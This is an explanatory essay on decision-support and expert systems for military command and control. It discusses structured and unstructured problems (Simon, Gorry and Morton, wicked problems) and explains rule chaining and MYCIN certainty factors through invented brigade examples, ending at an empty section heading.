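# Decision-support systems and expert systems in military command and control: structured and unstructured problems

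## Commanders, staffs and the decisions they make

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, and the people, procedures and equipment that support it. Since the 1970s, writers on computing and on command have discussed two kinds of program that might help with it: expert systems and decision-support systems. The main difference is that an expert system reaches a conclusion itself, whereas a decision-support system leaves that to the person using it. Which kind might suit a headquarters depends on the decision it has to make.

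A brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, must be ready to move before dawn, and its logistics officer has to work out how many tanker trucks to request. In this invented example, the brigade's vehicles will burn 150,000 litres of fuel over the next day, each truck carries 9,000 litres, the road allows two round trips, and one truck in ten is usually under repair. Allowing for breakdowns, the brigade needs 150,000 ÷ (9,000 × 2 × 0.9) = 9.3 trucks, so the officer asks for ten. Any trained officer or computer program given these figures would reach the same answer.

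In the next tent, the brigade commander is deciding whether to attack at all. Scouts report that the enemy has thinned out its line along a river. The enemy may be withdrawing, or it may be trying to lure the brigade across. An attack tonight could catch the enemy off balance, but it could also use up soldiers the division will need later in the week. No formula can make this decision, partly because the commander still has to decide what would count as a good result. Two experienced commanders with the same map could disagree, and the outcome might not show which of them had judged better.

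A program that calculated the fuel requirement by itself would save time and probably prevent some mistakes. To decide on the attack by itself, a program would need someone to specify beforehand how many casualties the far bank is worth. The commander would get more use from a program that presented maps, strengths and forecasts without recommending a decision, but the logistics officer wants a number. The two decisions also depend on each other. The 150,000-litre figure depends on whether the brigade attacks, the two round trips are possible only if the road stays open, and the commander cannot attack unless the fuel arrives.

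### Command, control and the staff

The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command and control as the authority and direction that a properly appointed commander exercises over subordinate forces to accomplish a mission. From 2012 the Army had used "mission command" both for this activity and for a philosophy of leaving subordinates room to act, which caused confusion. The 2019 manual brought back the term "command and control", and the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* presents mission command as the Army's approach to command and control.

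Command and control are different kinds of work. In *Decision Support Systems for Operational Level Command and Control*, a monograph he wrote as an Army major at Fort Leavenworth, Johnson (1990) tied command to perceiving and deciding. He described control as carrying out the decision by passing it to subordinates, watching whether they comply, and noticing when the situation has changed. The U.S. Army treats command as "more art than science" because it depends on judgement, and control as closer to science because it deals with things a staff can measure, such as movement rates, supply consumption and the effects of weapons.

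Under that division, the fuel calculation belongs to control and the attack to command. The two overlap, though. Somebody has to judge how tired the drivers are, and the Army acknowledges that control requires judgement about subordinates' abilities and about friction, the many small things that go wrong in any operation. Control can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with calculation. In *Decision Support Systems for Command and Control*, a U.S. Army War College paper, Cardenas (1997) cites the Charge of the Light Brigade in 1854, when subordinate leaders lacked a true picture of the field and misunderstood a badly phrased order.

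In Army doctrine, an individual holds command, never a headquarters, and the commander alone answers for what the command does or fails to do. Commanders may delegate authority to subordinates and staff, but they stay accountable for the result. Under this rule, a program cannot carry that responsibility, however good its recommendation.

The staff are the officers and soldiers who work for the commander, most of them in a particular field such as intelligence, operations or supply. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for junior leaders, when planning they seek out information in their own field, assess how it affects the possible plans, and build it into their recommendations. One purpose of this arrangement is to protect the commander's attention. Field Marshal Montgomery, whom Cardenas quotes, thought it vital for a senior commander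 to stay out of the details so as not to lose sight of the essentials.

An episode from May 1940 shows the same division of labour at a much higher level. Germany had invaded France, and the British were losing about three fighter squadrons every two days defending it. The French premier asked for ten more, and Churchill was determined to send them. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, thought that losses on that scale would leave Britain unable to defend itself. As Johnson tells it, E.C. Williams of Dowding's operational research section took two hours to project the Command's strength at current rates of loss and replacement, and again with losses doubled. His colleague Harold Lardner redrew the tables as graphs because he doubted that anyone would take them in easily. Dowding showed Churchill the graphs at a cabinet meeting on 15 May. Churchill refused the extra squadrons, and within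 days all but three of the squadrons already on the Continent were back in Britain.

The staff did the calculation, which was simple, but Churchill still had to weigh how much Britain owed its ally and how much risk at home that debt justified. The graphs' influence is somewhat uncertain because Johnson relies on an account of the meeting that dates from 1957, seventeen years later, and the article he cites for the episode is by Lardner, who drew the graphs.

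### The levels of war

Military writers also sort decisions by level. In the summary Johnson adopts, commanders at the tactical level are concerned with fighting, at the operational level with where and how to fight, and at the strategic level with whether to fight. The brigade's river crossing is tactical. A campaign of many such battles, usually involving more than one service, is operational. Its commander has to work out what military condition would achieve the strategic goal, what sequence of actions would produce it, and how to distribute the available forces across that sequence. Johnson borrows a comparison with house-building, in which the strategist is the architect, the tactician is the carpenter, and the operational commander is the construction engineer, who has to make sure the right amount of timber arrives on the right day.

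The levels exist to keep battles connected to a purpose. Without the context that the upper levels give, according to the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), tactical operations become a series of disconnected actions. But the scheme is younger and less settled than it looks. An analysis from the Australian Army Research Centre recalls that military thought recognised only strategy and tactics in the days when a nation fielded a single army and fought its battles one after another. LeFever (2020), in *Levels of Failure*, dates the operational level's arrival in American doctrine to the Army's 1982 manual, and argues that the three levels explain poorly how national policy connects to tactical action. The Army has since divided the strategic level into national and theatre levels, which makes four, and the U.S. Army's *Operations Change the Army’s Approach to Sustainment* describes all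 of them as conceptual, without finite boundaries. (A newer edition of the operations manual appeared in March 2025, as Maxwell (2025), in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, noted.)

Tactical and strategic decisions can both involve calculation as well as judgement. On the brigade's night, the fuel sum and the decision to attack were both tactical, and at the cabinet meeting of 1940 a strategic decision depended partly on a loss rate. Johnson argued for nearly the reverse of a scale that runs from calculation at the lowest level to judgement at the highest. He held that command dominates at the tactical level and control at the operational level, since a campaign commander has limited forces and must ration and sequence them. He inferred that better tools for control would improve operational command and control as a whole. He supports this with reasoning and a diagram, but no measurements. His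 argument is also hard to reconcile with one of the tasks he lists for the same commander, anticipating when and where each side's effort will pass its peak, which takes a good deal of judgement.

The word "operational" may confuse readers who come from business computing. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, an MIT working paper that shaped much of the later discussion, Gorry and Morton (1971) adopted a scale of management whose lowest level is "operational control", the efficient performance of set tasks such as making a particular part. In war, the operational level is the middle one.

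### Courses of action and the phases of a decision

A course of action is one possible plan for accomplishing a mission. The commander and staff compare it with other plans. A brigade at a river, for example, might cross by the bridge tonight, cross upstream at dawn, or hold where it is. The U.S. Army defines decision making as selecting the course of action most favourable to the mission. Its definition also covers later adjustments and knowing whether and when to decide.

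Johnson takes three tests for a plan from a 1942 U.S. Naval War College text. A plan is suitable if it would produce the effect the commander wants, feasible if the resources suffice, and acceptable if the result is worth the losses and risks. The fuel calculation is part of the feasibility test, so the decision to attack involves some arithmetic. A program could do a fair amount of that test. It would have more trouble with acceptability, because picking the plan with the lowest expected losses would not settle the question. The U.S. Army warns that the riskiest course may offer the greatest opportunity, and gives the example of a frontal attack that takes heavy losses but pins the enemy's main force so that other units can go around it.

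The standard way of taking a decision apart comes from Herbert Simon, an American student of organisations and of human problem-solving, in a book of 1960 that Gorry and Morton quote at length. Simon distinguished three phases:

- **Intelligence** is searching one's surroundings for conditions that call for a decision.
- **Design** is inventing, developing and analysing possible courses of action.
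- **Choice** is selecting one of them.

He said he was borrowing the military meaning of "intelligence", which in a headquarters is usually information about the enemy. His sense is wider and includes noticing that one's own fuel is running low.

General Matthew Ridgway's first days in Korea illustrate the intelligence phase. In December 1950 he took over the Eighth Army, which was retreating before a Chinese offensive and had just lost its commander in a jeep accident. In his memoir, which the U.S. Army excerpts in its manual, he writes that he meant first to get General MacArthur's estimate of the situation, hear the staff's appraisal, and then call on every commander in his battle area and judge from the man's face how firm he was. He could make "the big decision whether to stand and hold, or to attack" only after that. Much of what he was looking for would never have reached him in a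 written report. The brigade's staff are engaged in design when they sketch the two crossings and work out timings and forces for each. Churchill's refusal of the squadrons is an example of choice.

The fuel decision passes through the same phases, and a rule can handle every one of them. Gorry and Morton use stock control as their example of a fully structured problem, in the simple case where demand, delivery times and costs are all known. A problem exists when stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to order, and the order follows automatically. A brigade's fuel point on a quiet day is close to this case, but on the night of an attack nobody knows the demand or the delivery times.

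The phases also don't follow a strict sequence. Simon wrote of "wheels within wheels". A staff officer designing the upstream crossing may find that nobody knows whether the bank will bear a tank, and have to send a patrol to check. Sending the patrol is a small decision with its own intelligence, design and choice phases. The work continues after the choice because the enemy responds to it. Pomerol and Adam (2008), in *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems*, count review as a fourth phase of Simon's model, and the command cycle Cardenas describes ends with sensing the situation again and starting over.

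### Two kinds of program and the usual pairing

An expert system is a program that applies recorded specialist knowledge, usually as if-then rules, to reach conclusions in a narrow field. A decision-support system is an interactive system of data, models and displays that helps a person decide but leaves the decision to them. The usual view is that expert systems suit routine, structured tasks that a procedure can settle, while decision-support systems suit ill-defined tasks that need judgement. On that view, the logistics officer would get an expert system and the brigade commander would get a decision-support system.

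The reasoning behind this pairing has some merit. Gorry and Morton held that a computer can take over much or all of a structured decision, but that for a problem with no structure in any phase it can only offer access to data and useful ways of displaying it. Cardenas likewise described decision-support systems as aimed at "less well structured" problems. But these arguments rest on the nature of the tasks, and a trial comparing the two kinds of program would be stronger evidence. Johnson's version of the pairing is nearly true by definition. He calls a task structured if a computer can solve it without human judgement, so no structured task could need a system that supports judgement.

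Cardenas also departs from the pairing in his own proposal. He wants expert systems inside the strategic commander's decision aid, where they would help interpret intelligence and work out what a port could handle as forces arrived. The pairing should therefore be treated as a claim to test. It holds only if people can sort a commander's problems into the two kinds before choosing a program, and if each program does better on its own kind than the other would.

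## What makes a problem structured or unstructured

In computing, "structured" and "unstructured" replaced "programmed" and "nonprogrammed", an older pair of terms for decisions in organisations. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Simon calls a decision programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and someone has worked out a definite procedure for it. A decision is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is novel, unstructured and consequential, so that people have no ready procedure and must rely on their general capacity to think. Gorry and Morton, who quote the passage, stress that Simon meant these as the ends of a continuum.

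A program in this sense doesn't require a computer. A headquarters' standing order to request fuel whenever stock runs low is a program, even if a corporal carries it out by hand.

Simon gave three reasons why a decision might be nonprogrammed, meaning that there is no ready procedure for making it. It may never have come up before, its nature may be elusive or complex, or it may be so important that it deserves its own treatment. One reason can apply without the others. A staff may have calculated fuel needs many times, but a general may still want to go through the figures from scratch before an invasion. On Simon's account, the high stakes make that decision nonprogrammed, even though a formula could settle it.

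Gorry and Morton kept the distinction but preferred the terms "structured" and "unstructured", because these depended less on the computer and more on the basic character of the problem-solving. The new terms also suggest that structure is a feature of the problem itself, which any competent person would find there, whereas the older term "programmed" describes what an organisation has done about a decision.

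### The grid of 1971

Gorry and Morton crossed the degree of structure with three kinds of managerial activity, which they took from Robert Anthony's *Planning and Control Systems* (1965). Operational control is the lowest of the three. Management control is the work of seeing that the organisation uses its resources well, and strategic planning is the choice of its objectives and of the resources and policies for reaching them. The resulting grid became known as the Gorry and Scott Morton framework, after the second author's full surname, and writers have since redrawn it with AI in mind. Its examples come from business:

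| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Largely structured** | Processing a customer's order; reordering stock | Comparing costs with the budget; short-term forecasting | Choosing an oil company's mix of tankers and pipelines; siting a factory |
| **Largely unstructured** | Scheduling jobs on machines; controlling a project | Preparing a budget; planning sales and production | Buying another company; planning a new product |

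An oil company's choice between large tankers, small tankers and pipelines is strategic, but Gorry and Morton thought a simulation would probably settle it, because the answer depends largely on economics. In 1971 they knew of no good automatic method for scheduling jobs in a workshop, a much lower-level decision.

Semi-structured decisions lie between the two rows. Gorry and Morton define them as decisions in which one or two of Simon's phases (intelligence, design and choice) are unstructured and the rest can follow a procedure. Suppose a supply officer has to decide whether a road has become too dangerous to use. Noticing the danger takes judgement, because the officer has to piece together scattered reports. Once the officer has closed the road, a program can list the other routes and pick the quickest. Gorry and Morton suggested that when finding the problem is the difficult part, as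 it is here, a person and a computer should share that work and the computer should do the rest.

Gorry and Morton also expected the line between the rows to move. Reordering stock had once been the job of a well-paid middle manager, whose skill could make a large difference to profits. By 1971, a formula for the order quantity did better than most people, on average, for standard items. They didn't expect managers to run out of work, since "for every one we solve there are ten to turn our attention to". If a decision can change rows when someone discovers a formula, its place on the grid depends partly on what people know at the time.

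The two axes of the grid also overlap. Lerch and Mantei (1984), in *A Framework for Computer Support in Managerial Decision Making*, pointed out that most strategic decisions are unstructured and most operational-control decisions are structured, so the level of management often adds little to what a designer already knows from the degree of structure. They replaced that axis with the phase of the decision. They also thought that "unstructured" was too broad, because a person who can't think of any options needs different help from one who can't say which outcome would be better.

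Two studies have tested part of the framework. Gorry and Scott Morton had claimed that different levels of management need different information. Operational control needs detailed, accurate and current information, mostly from inside the organisation, while strategic planning needs broad, less precise summaries, often from outside. *An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework* (Kirs, Sanders and colleagues, 1989) reports a laboratory test of this claim with MBA students. The study was a response to complaints that even widely accepted frameworks lacked empirical support and used terms that nobody could measure. Its results firmly supported the assumption that these information attributes vary with the type of system in the predicted direction.

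The support was qualified, because how well the students could tell the attributes apart depended partly on how the researchers presented the material and partly on the students' field dependence, which is how much a thing's surroundings affect a person's perception of it. Two people could therefore describe the same system's information differently. The result also concerns which information goes with which type of system. It is not direct evidence that people can reliably sort decisions by structure, or that one kind of program works better than another for either kind of decision. Because the subjects were MBA students in a laboratory, the result may not apply to a military staff at war.

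Hayen (2006), in *Investigating Decision Support Systems Frameworks*, tested the same claims on 45 published cases of decision-support systems. He used systems for recurring decisions as a proxy for operational control and systems for one-off decisions as a proxy for strategic planning. Five of the seven information attributes differed significantly between the two groups: level of detail, time horizon, currency, accuracy and frequency of use. Source (internal or external) and scope (narrow or wide) did not. A statistical model with all seven attributes did not significantly predict the type of system (p = 0.13), but a model without source and scope did (p = 0.03). The second result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because Hayen chose which attributes to drop by looking at the same 45 cases.

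Hayen classed 69% of the cases as semi-structured, 27% as structured and 4% as unstructured. These percentages don't measure how common each kind of decision is, because his working definition of a decision-support system already mentioned semi-structured tasks. They fit the idea that builders look for problems with at least one part they can compute.

### Two companies and two bridges

Lerch and Mantei borrow a more exact definition from Mason and Mitroff. A problem is structured if the decision maker knows the available actions, their possible outcomes and the utility of each outcome, meaning how much it is worth to the decision maker. If any of these is missing, the problem is unstructured. A structured problem can still involve risk, where each outcome has a known probability, or uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown.

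An invented example shows how this works. Two bridges are down, and a brigade has two engineer companies, each of which must repair a different bridge by dawn. Company A has a 0.8 chance of finishing bridge 1 in time and a 0.6 chance of finishing bridge 2. Company B's chances are 0.7 and 0.3. If each bridge is worth 10 points to the brigade, the expected scores are:

- A to bridge 1 and B to bridge 2: (0.8 × 10) + (0.3 × 10) = 11
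- A to bridge 2 and B to bridge 1: (0.6 × 10) + (0.7 × 10) = 13

Company A is more likely to succeed at either bridge, by 0.1 at bridge 1 and by 0.3 at bridge 2. The brigade therefore does better to send A to bridge 2, even though A's own chance of success is lower there. A hurried officer might well send A to bridge 1, a mistake that a program would not make.

Now suppose bridge 2 is worth *v* points instead of 10. The first plan scores 8 + 0.3*v* and the second scores 7 + 0.6*v*. They are equal when 0.3*v* = 1, so *v* is about 3.3. Below that value, the first plan becomes the better one. If bridge 2 is worth 2 points, for instance, the plans score 8.6 and 8.2, so company A should go to bridge 1.

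The arithmetic does not determine *v*. Bridge 2 may be worth more than bridge 1 if the commander means to attack across it, or almost nothing if the attack will go in elsewhere. Where to attack depends on the commander's judgement about the enemy. By Mason and Mitroff's definition, the bridge problem changes from unstructured to structured once the commander has made that decision.

The calculation still makes the judgement easier, because the commander only has to decide whether bridge 2 is worth more or less than a third of bridge 1, rather than put an exact value on it. For many plans of attack, the answer would be obvious.

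The example makes two other assumptions that are easier to miss. The first is that each bridge is useful without the other, which is why the scores can be added. If the attack needs both, the plans should be compared by the chance that both bridges will open. Provided the two repairs succeed or fail independently, that chance is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% under the first plan and 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% under the second. The second assumption is that the companies must work at different bridges. If someone questions that rule, and two companies at one bridge would have independent chances of finishing it, sending both to bridge 1 would succeed 94% of the time and score 9.4. That beats both original plans whenever bridge 2 is worth less than 4 points. The plan that had looked right for a low-value bridge 2 is then never the best one, but a program limited to the original two options would still recommend it.

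### Simon's six criteria

In 1973 Simon returned to the subject with a stricter test. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, thought a formal definition impossible and offered six criteria instead. A problem is well structured to the extent that it has some or all of the following:

1. a definite test for any proposed solution, which a machine could apply;
2. a way of representing the starting point, the goal and every state the solver might reach or consider on the way;
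3. a way of representing the permitted moves, and any others the solver might consider;
4. a way of representing everything the solver can learn about the problem;
5. if the solution involves acting on the outside world, a completely accurate account of how the world will respond;
6. all of this with a practicable amount of computation and search.

The bridge problem easily meets only the sixth of these criteria, since the calculations take a minute. There is no definite test for a solution until the commander has decided what the bridges are worth. The first description of the problem omitted the option of sending both companies to one bridge. The probability of 0.8 is someone's estimate, and one well-placed shell could make it wrong.

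Simon concluded that chess is well structured "in the small", while a player considers a single move, and ill structured "in the large", over the whole game. Chess has fixed rules, a board that both players can see and a definite way to win. Simon accepted that the best move exists in principle, but finding it would take far too much computation. A chess program therefore works with an approximate score for each position, and the highest-scoring move may still lose the game. Players also cannot undo the consequences of a move, and the opponent's reply is often unexpected, so they have to keep redefining the problem.

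Simon added that the best chess programs of his day played only modestly. Programs now play far better than any person, although nobody has worked out perfect play from the opening position. The whole game is still ill structured by his criteria, so a lack of structure in his sense doesn't show that a task needs a human.

The same pattern appears in design. Simon quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship in the early twentieth century. The First Sea Lord and his assistant stated in general terms the speed, range, armament and armour they wanted. The Director of Naval Construction sketched alternative ships with forecasts of size and cost. After the Sea Lords agreed on one, the engineers placed the propellers and funnels, the ordnance department placed the guns and magazines, and other specialists added torpedoes, wiring, boats and signals. About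 fourteen departments had a say in the final details. The most difficult stage came towards the end, when the departments' requirements conflicted and a round-table conference had to agree on compromises.

In Simon's reading, each department had a fairly well-structured task, but the process as a whole met none of his six criteria. A solver working this way handles one manageable piece at a time, while new requirements and options from its memory or a colleague keep changing the problem. The weakness is that the pieces interact, so a later step may undo an earlier solution without anyone noticing, as could happen if the staff assigned the engineer companies before someone else moved the attack.

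Simon said, with a slight hedge, that no well-structured problems exist, only ill-structured ones that people have formalised for a problem solver. He accepted that much of the effort in solving problems goes into giving them structure, but he rejected the idea that all the real thinking happens there. He and Allen Newell had argued that, if it did, a person given several tasks of the same kind would find only the first one a problem.

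He wanted to defend artificial intelligence. If the boundary was vague, and a large store of relevant knowledge might be all that separated the two kinds of problem, then programs could tackle ill-structured problems with existing methods. He supported this by analysing examples, but ran no experiment comparing how people or programs handled the two kinds.

The comparison between chess and a battleship also leaves out that chess has an agreed goal. Two players may disagree about the best move, but both know what checkmate is. The Admiralty's departments had to negotiate what would count as a good ship, and they could not have decided how much armour to give up for speed just by learning more about guns or engines.

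### Wicked problems and problems with an enemy

Rittel and Webber (1973) were mainly concerned with disagreement about goals in social planning. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, they held that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so it makes no sense, without severe qualifications, to speak of the optimal solution to a social problem. They called such problems "wicked", meaning extremely difficult, and contrasted them with "tame" ones.

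The U.S. Army pamphlet *Commander's Appreciation and Campaign Design* (2008) adapted the idea for soldiers during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It divides problems into three classes by how much professionals would agree about them.

Tank gunnery is the pamphlet's example of a well-structured problem. The problem is self-evident, one solution is correct, and crews succeed by perfecting the technique. A battalion's defence of a position is medium-structured. Trained officers will agree on the kind of problem, the appropriate tasks and the result they want, but they may disagree about how to apply the manual to a particular hill and enemy. When a problem is ill-structured, they can't agree on what the problem is, so they also disagree about how to solve it, what the end state should be and whether it is achievable.

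The pamphlet lists eleven traits of ill-structured problems, adapted from Rittel. The two it treats as most important are that the problem has no definitive formulation and that nobody can understand it without proposing a solution. For example, a commander who thinks a failed local economy caused an insurgency will plan differently from one who blames bad government. Several other traits make it hard to learn from results. Every action changes the situation irreversibly, its effects may take a long time to appear, and nobody can ever declare the problem solved. In practice, work stops when leaders judge the situation good enough or when the will or resources run out.

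Simon suggested that well-structured and ill-structured problems might differ only in the size of the knowledge base. The Army instead explains difficulty by separating structural complexity, which is the number of parts in a system, from interactive complexity, which depends on how freely the parts can act and how many links connect them. A microchip may have billions of circuits and still respond predictably, while a small group of friends can behave unpredictably. On the Army's account, even a very small system can be ill structured if its parts are people.

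Professional agreement is a practical test, since a headquarters could give the same case to five officers and compare their answers. But officers may agree because they learned from the same manual, and an enemy who has read it may plan around their shared answer. The pamphlet drew its scheme from wargames held between 2005 and 2007 and from recent operations. It describes the process as experimental and reports no trial in which officers sorted problems into the three classes.

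A task can stop being structured when the enemy adapts, even if its goal stays the same. Suppose a convoy must choose between two roads each night, and the enemy can ambush only one. The convoy would lose six trucks in an ambush on the north road and three on the south road. The obvious rule is to always take the south road, but once the enemy notices, the convoy loses three trucks every night.

The planner can do better by choosing at random, taking the north road one night in three. The convoy then loses an average of two trucks a night whether the enemy watches the north road (⅓ × 6 = 2) or the south road (⅔ × 3 = 2). So the planner can use a procedure even against an opponent who adapts, as long as the opponent keeps to the options in the calculation. If the enemy starts mining the depot gate, which both routes use, the calculation no longer describes the problem.

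Enemies do learn at this speed. During the fighting in Lebanon in 2006, the Israeli army gathered lessons from each day's operations and distributed printed digests down to company level by the next day. Gil Ariely, the ground forces' chief knowledge officer, whom the U.S. Army quotes, said this was necessary because Hezbollah could also learn in short cycles. The U.S. Army similarly says of its medium-structured example that a defence can succeed against one enemy commander and fail against another in exactly the same circumstances.

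### Where the structure lies

The hard cases leave open whether structure lies in the problem, in the person or machine solving it, or in what people know at the time. Simon answered that structure is a relation between the problem and its solver. His criteria generally compare a problem's features with the power of a particular solver, and what they count as "practicable" computation depends on the solver's speed and patience.

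How structured a problem is depends heavily on the solver's experience. An engineer officer who has repaired forty bridges sees at once which damage is serious, what materials the job needs and which two or three methods are worth considering. A lieutenant repairing her first bridge may face the same damage, but she has to discover what the options are. The repair is a fairly structured problem for the veteran and an ill-structured one for the lieutenant. The veteran still has work to do, as Newell and Simon's argument about repeated tasks would predict, but has already framed most of the problem.

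A problem that is structured for the veteran may still be unstructured for the veteran's headquarters. Gorry and Morton observed that in unstructured areas, managers usually rely on models they have never put into words. Until someone gets the veteran to explain the method and writes it down, neither the lieutenant nor a programmer can use it.

Orders can also give a problem structure. The U.S. Army illustrates this by comparing two brigade commanders. If the Warsaw Pact had attacked Western Europe in the 1980s, higher headquarters would have framed the problem, leaving a brigade commander mainly to plan and execute. In June 2006 Colonel Sean MacFarland took his brigade to Ramadi, an Iraqi city where insurgents were strong. His guidance, as he recalled it, was "Fix Ramadi, but don't destroy it. Don't do a Fallujah", a reference to a city badly damaged in an American assault two years earlier.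 He had to work out what fixing Ramadi meant. The enemy and the country also differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but much of the difference lay in how far higher headquarters had already defined the problem.

A practical objection to Simon's answer is that if structure depends on the solver, a planner can't inspect a problem, label it unstructured and then choose a suitable program, because a more capable program might change the label. The objection is sound, but the distinction still has meaning, because a given staff, at a given time and with the procedures it has, either can or cannot write down the options, the outcomes and their worth.

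The objection about values is harder to answer. Better knowledge can turn the reordering of stock into a formula, and it might improve the estimate of company B's chances at bridge 2. It won't settle how many casualties a bridgehead is worth, because officers who agreed on every fact could still disagree about that. Someone with authority can set a figure so that the calculation can go ahead, but this doesn't resolve the disagreement, and a bad figure will produce a bad plan even if the calculation is correct.

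Kaliardos and Hansman (1999), in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, a study of how to divide work between people and machines, used "semi-structured" to describe the way someone makes a decision rather than the problem. On their account, the structured parts of a process are those that its designers fully prescribe in advance, such as formal procedures and traditional algorithms. The unstructured parts are those that the designers leave open until the system is in use. These include intuition and judgement, but also neural networks, which learn from examples how to respond. A designer who includes such parts gives up some control to gain flexibility.

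This removes the link that Johnson's definition made between structured tasks and tasks a computer can do without human judgement. A neural network that estimated the engineers' chances from past repairs would run without human judgement, but nobody would have specified in advance how it weighed one repair against another. Once the commander had said where the brigade would attack, the calculation that assigns the companies would be structured in both senses. If a scout then reported that the enemy had moved, the value of bridge 2 would no longer be settled.

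## How expert systems work and what armed forces used them for

Expert systems were an attempt to write down enough of a specialist's knowledge, such as that of a veteran bridge engineer, for a program to apply it. In their master's thesis, *An Initial Study Examining the Feasibility of Expert System Technology*, the U.S. Marine officers Albano and Gearhart (1988) quote an argument for building such systems: human experts are scarce, have to be paid and aren't always reliable, and much of their knowledge is lost when they die.

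In *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)*, a thesis from the same naval school, Sherwood (1988) writes that the first researchers had expected a fast computer and some general laws of reasoning to be enough. By 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, an American pioneer of the field, had concluded that a program's power came from its knowledge of the subject far more than from its method of inference.

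An expert system stores its knowledge separately from the software that applies it. The knowledge base contains facts that specialists agree on, such as the range of a howitzer, and heuristics, rules of thumb that they seldom write down. The situation data describe the case at hand. The inference engine finds the rules that apply to those data and draws conclusions from them, and an explanation facility displays the rules and facts behind each conclusion. Because of this separation, developers could start from a "shell", an expert system with an empty knowledge base, and fill it with rules about medicine or gunnery.

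### Forward from facts, backward from a hypothesis

Suppose that the brigade at the river has a small expert system for judging sites on the enemy's side. It has four invented rules:

1. If a site contains evenly spaced heavy vehicles and lies 5 to 15 km behind the enemy's front, it is an artillery battery.
2. If ammunition trucks are parked at a site, it is an artillery battery.
3. If a site is an artillery battery and the crossing point is within range of its guns, it threatens the crossing.
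4. If a site threatens the crossing and the brigade's guns can reach it, it goes on the target list.

An aerial photograph shows six evenly spaced heavy vehicles in a wood 8 km behind the enemy's front. The crossing point is 9 km from the wood. The enemy's guns have a range of 15 km, and the brigade's guns can reach the wood.

In forward chaining, the engine starts from these facts and looks for rules whose "if" part they satisfy. On the first pass only rule 1 qualifies, so the engine adds "the wood holds an artillery battery" to the situation data. That new fact, with the two distances, satisfies rule 3, and the engine adds "the wood threatens the crossing". Rule 4 now applies, and the wood goes on the target list.

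Backward chaining starts from a hypothesis and works towards the evidence. An officer may want to know only whether the wood threatens the crossing. The engine finds that hypothesis in the "then" part of rule 3 and checks what the rule requires. The range is sufficient, but the data don't yet include an artillery battery, so the engine looks for rules that could establish one and finds two. It tries rule 1 first, and if nobody has entered the spacing of the vehicles, the program prompts the officer for it. It never reaches rule 4 or requests the range of the brigade's guns, because the question doesn't depend on them.

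If rules 1 and 2 both fail, the program can't establish that the wood is a threat. An officer in a hurry could easily take that to mean the wood is safe.

Forward chaining suits a headquarters that receives a stream of reports and wants to know what follows from them, while backward chaining suits answering a specific question. With four rules the choice hardly matters, but with several thousand it determines how much searching the engine does and how many questions the user has to answer. Some systems combine the two, and many use meta-rules to set the order in which the engine tries the ordinary rules.

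When the officer asks why the wood is on the target list, the program can display rules 4, 3 and 1 along with the facts that satisfied them. Sherwood thought this essential because no senior naval officer would accept a computer's recommendation without seeing how the computer reached it. The display helps an officer catch a wrong distance or a doubtful rule. It doesn't show why anyone believed rule 1, or anything the rules omit, such as a village in the wood or the chance that shelling it will give away the attack.

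### Certainty factors

Evenly spaced vehicles are not always guns, so rule 1 needs a way to represent uncertainty. The best-known method, certainty factors, comes from MYCIN, a 1970s expert system for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. According to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article, Shortliffe and Buchanan developed the method for MYCIN, and it became the standard in rule-based systems.

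A certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1. According to *Using Certainty Factors (MYCIN)*, it represents a change in belief. A positive number means that the evidence makes the hypothesis more credible, a negative number means less credible, and zero means no change. In MYCIN, physicians estimated the numbers. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) describes them as reflecting how far a piece of evidence tends to prove or disprove a hypothesis.

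Say that an artillery specialist gives rule 1 a factor of 0.6 and rule 2 a factor of 0.5, and that the wood turns out to contain ammunition trucks as well. When two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN's formula lets the second close part of the gap that the first has left:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The order makes no difference, because 0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) is also 0.8. More supporting evidence always raises the total, which never goes above 1.

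The formula looks arbitrary, and *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of a certainty factor was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. It proposed redefining the factors to fit the functions. Under the new definition, a certainty factor is a rescaled likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false.

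One suitable scale for positive factors sets the certainty factor at 1 − 1/ratio, so 0.6 stands for a ratio of 2.5 and 0.5 for a ratio of 2. Under probability theory, an analyst can multiply the two ratios if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the site is a battery and when it isn't. The product is 5, which converts to a certainty factor of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, the same as MYCIN's answer.

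If one such wood in ten holds a battery, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 9. A ratio of 5 raises them to 5 to 9, so the wood has about a 36% chance of holding a battery, not 80%. An officer who took 0.8 for a probability would be more than twice as confident as the evidence warrants.

Even 0.8 is too high if both rules rest on the same report. For example, the vehicles and the trucks might appear in a single photograph, and both might be dummies that the enemy set out for the camera, so that both cues mislead together. In the extreme case, any photograph that shows the vehicles also shows the trucks. The second cue then adds no information, so the ratio should stay at 2.5, the certainty factor at 0.6 and the probability at about 22%. Most real cases would lie between this extreme and full independence, but the formula gives 0.8 for all of them.

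A careful designer could merge the two rules into one, but would have to spot the overlap in advance, and in a large knowledge base it may be several rules back. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Shortliffe, who had co-devised certainty factors, and Heckerman recommend belief networks instead, arguing that they overcome many of the factors' limitations. A belief network is a diagram of what depends on what, with probabilities attached, so the photograph can appear once with links to both cues.

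### Getting the knowledge out of specialists

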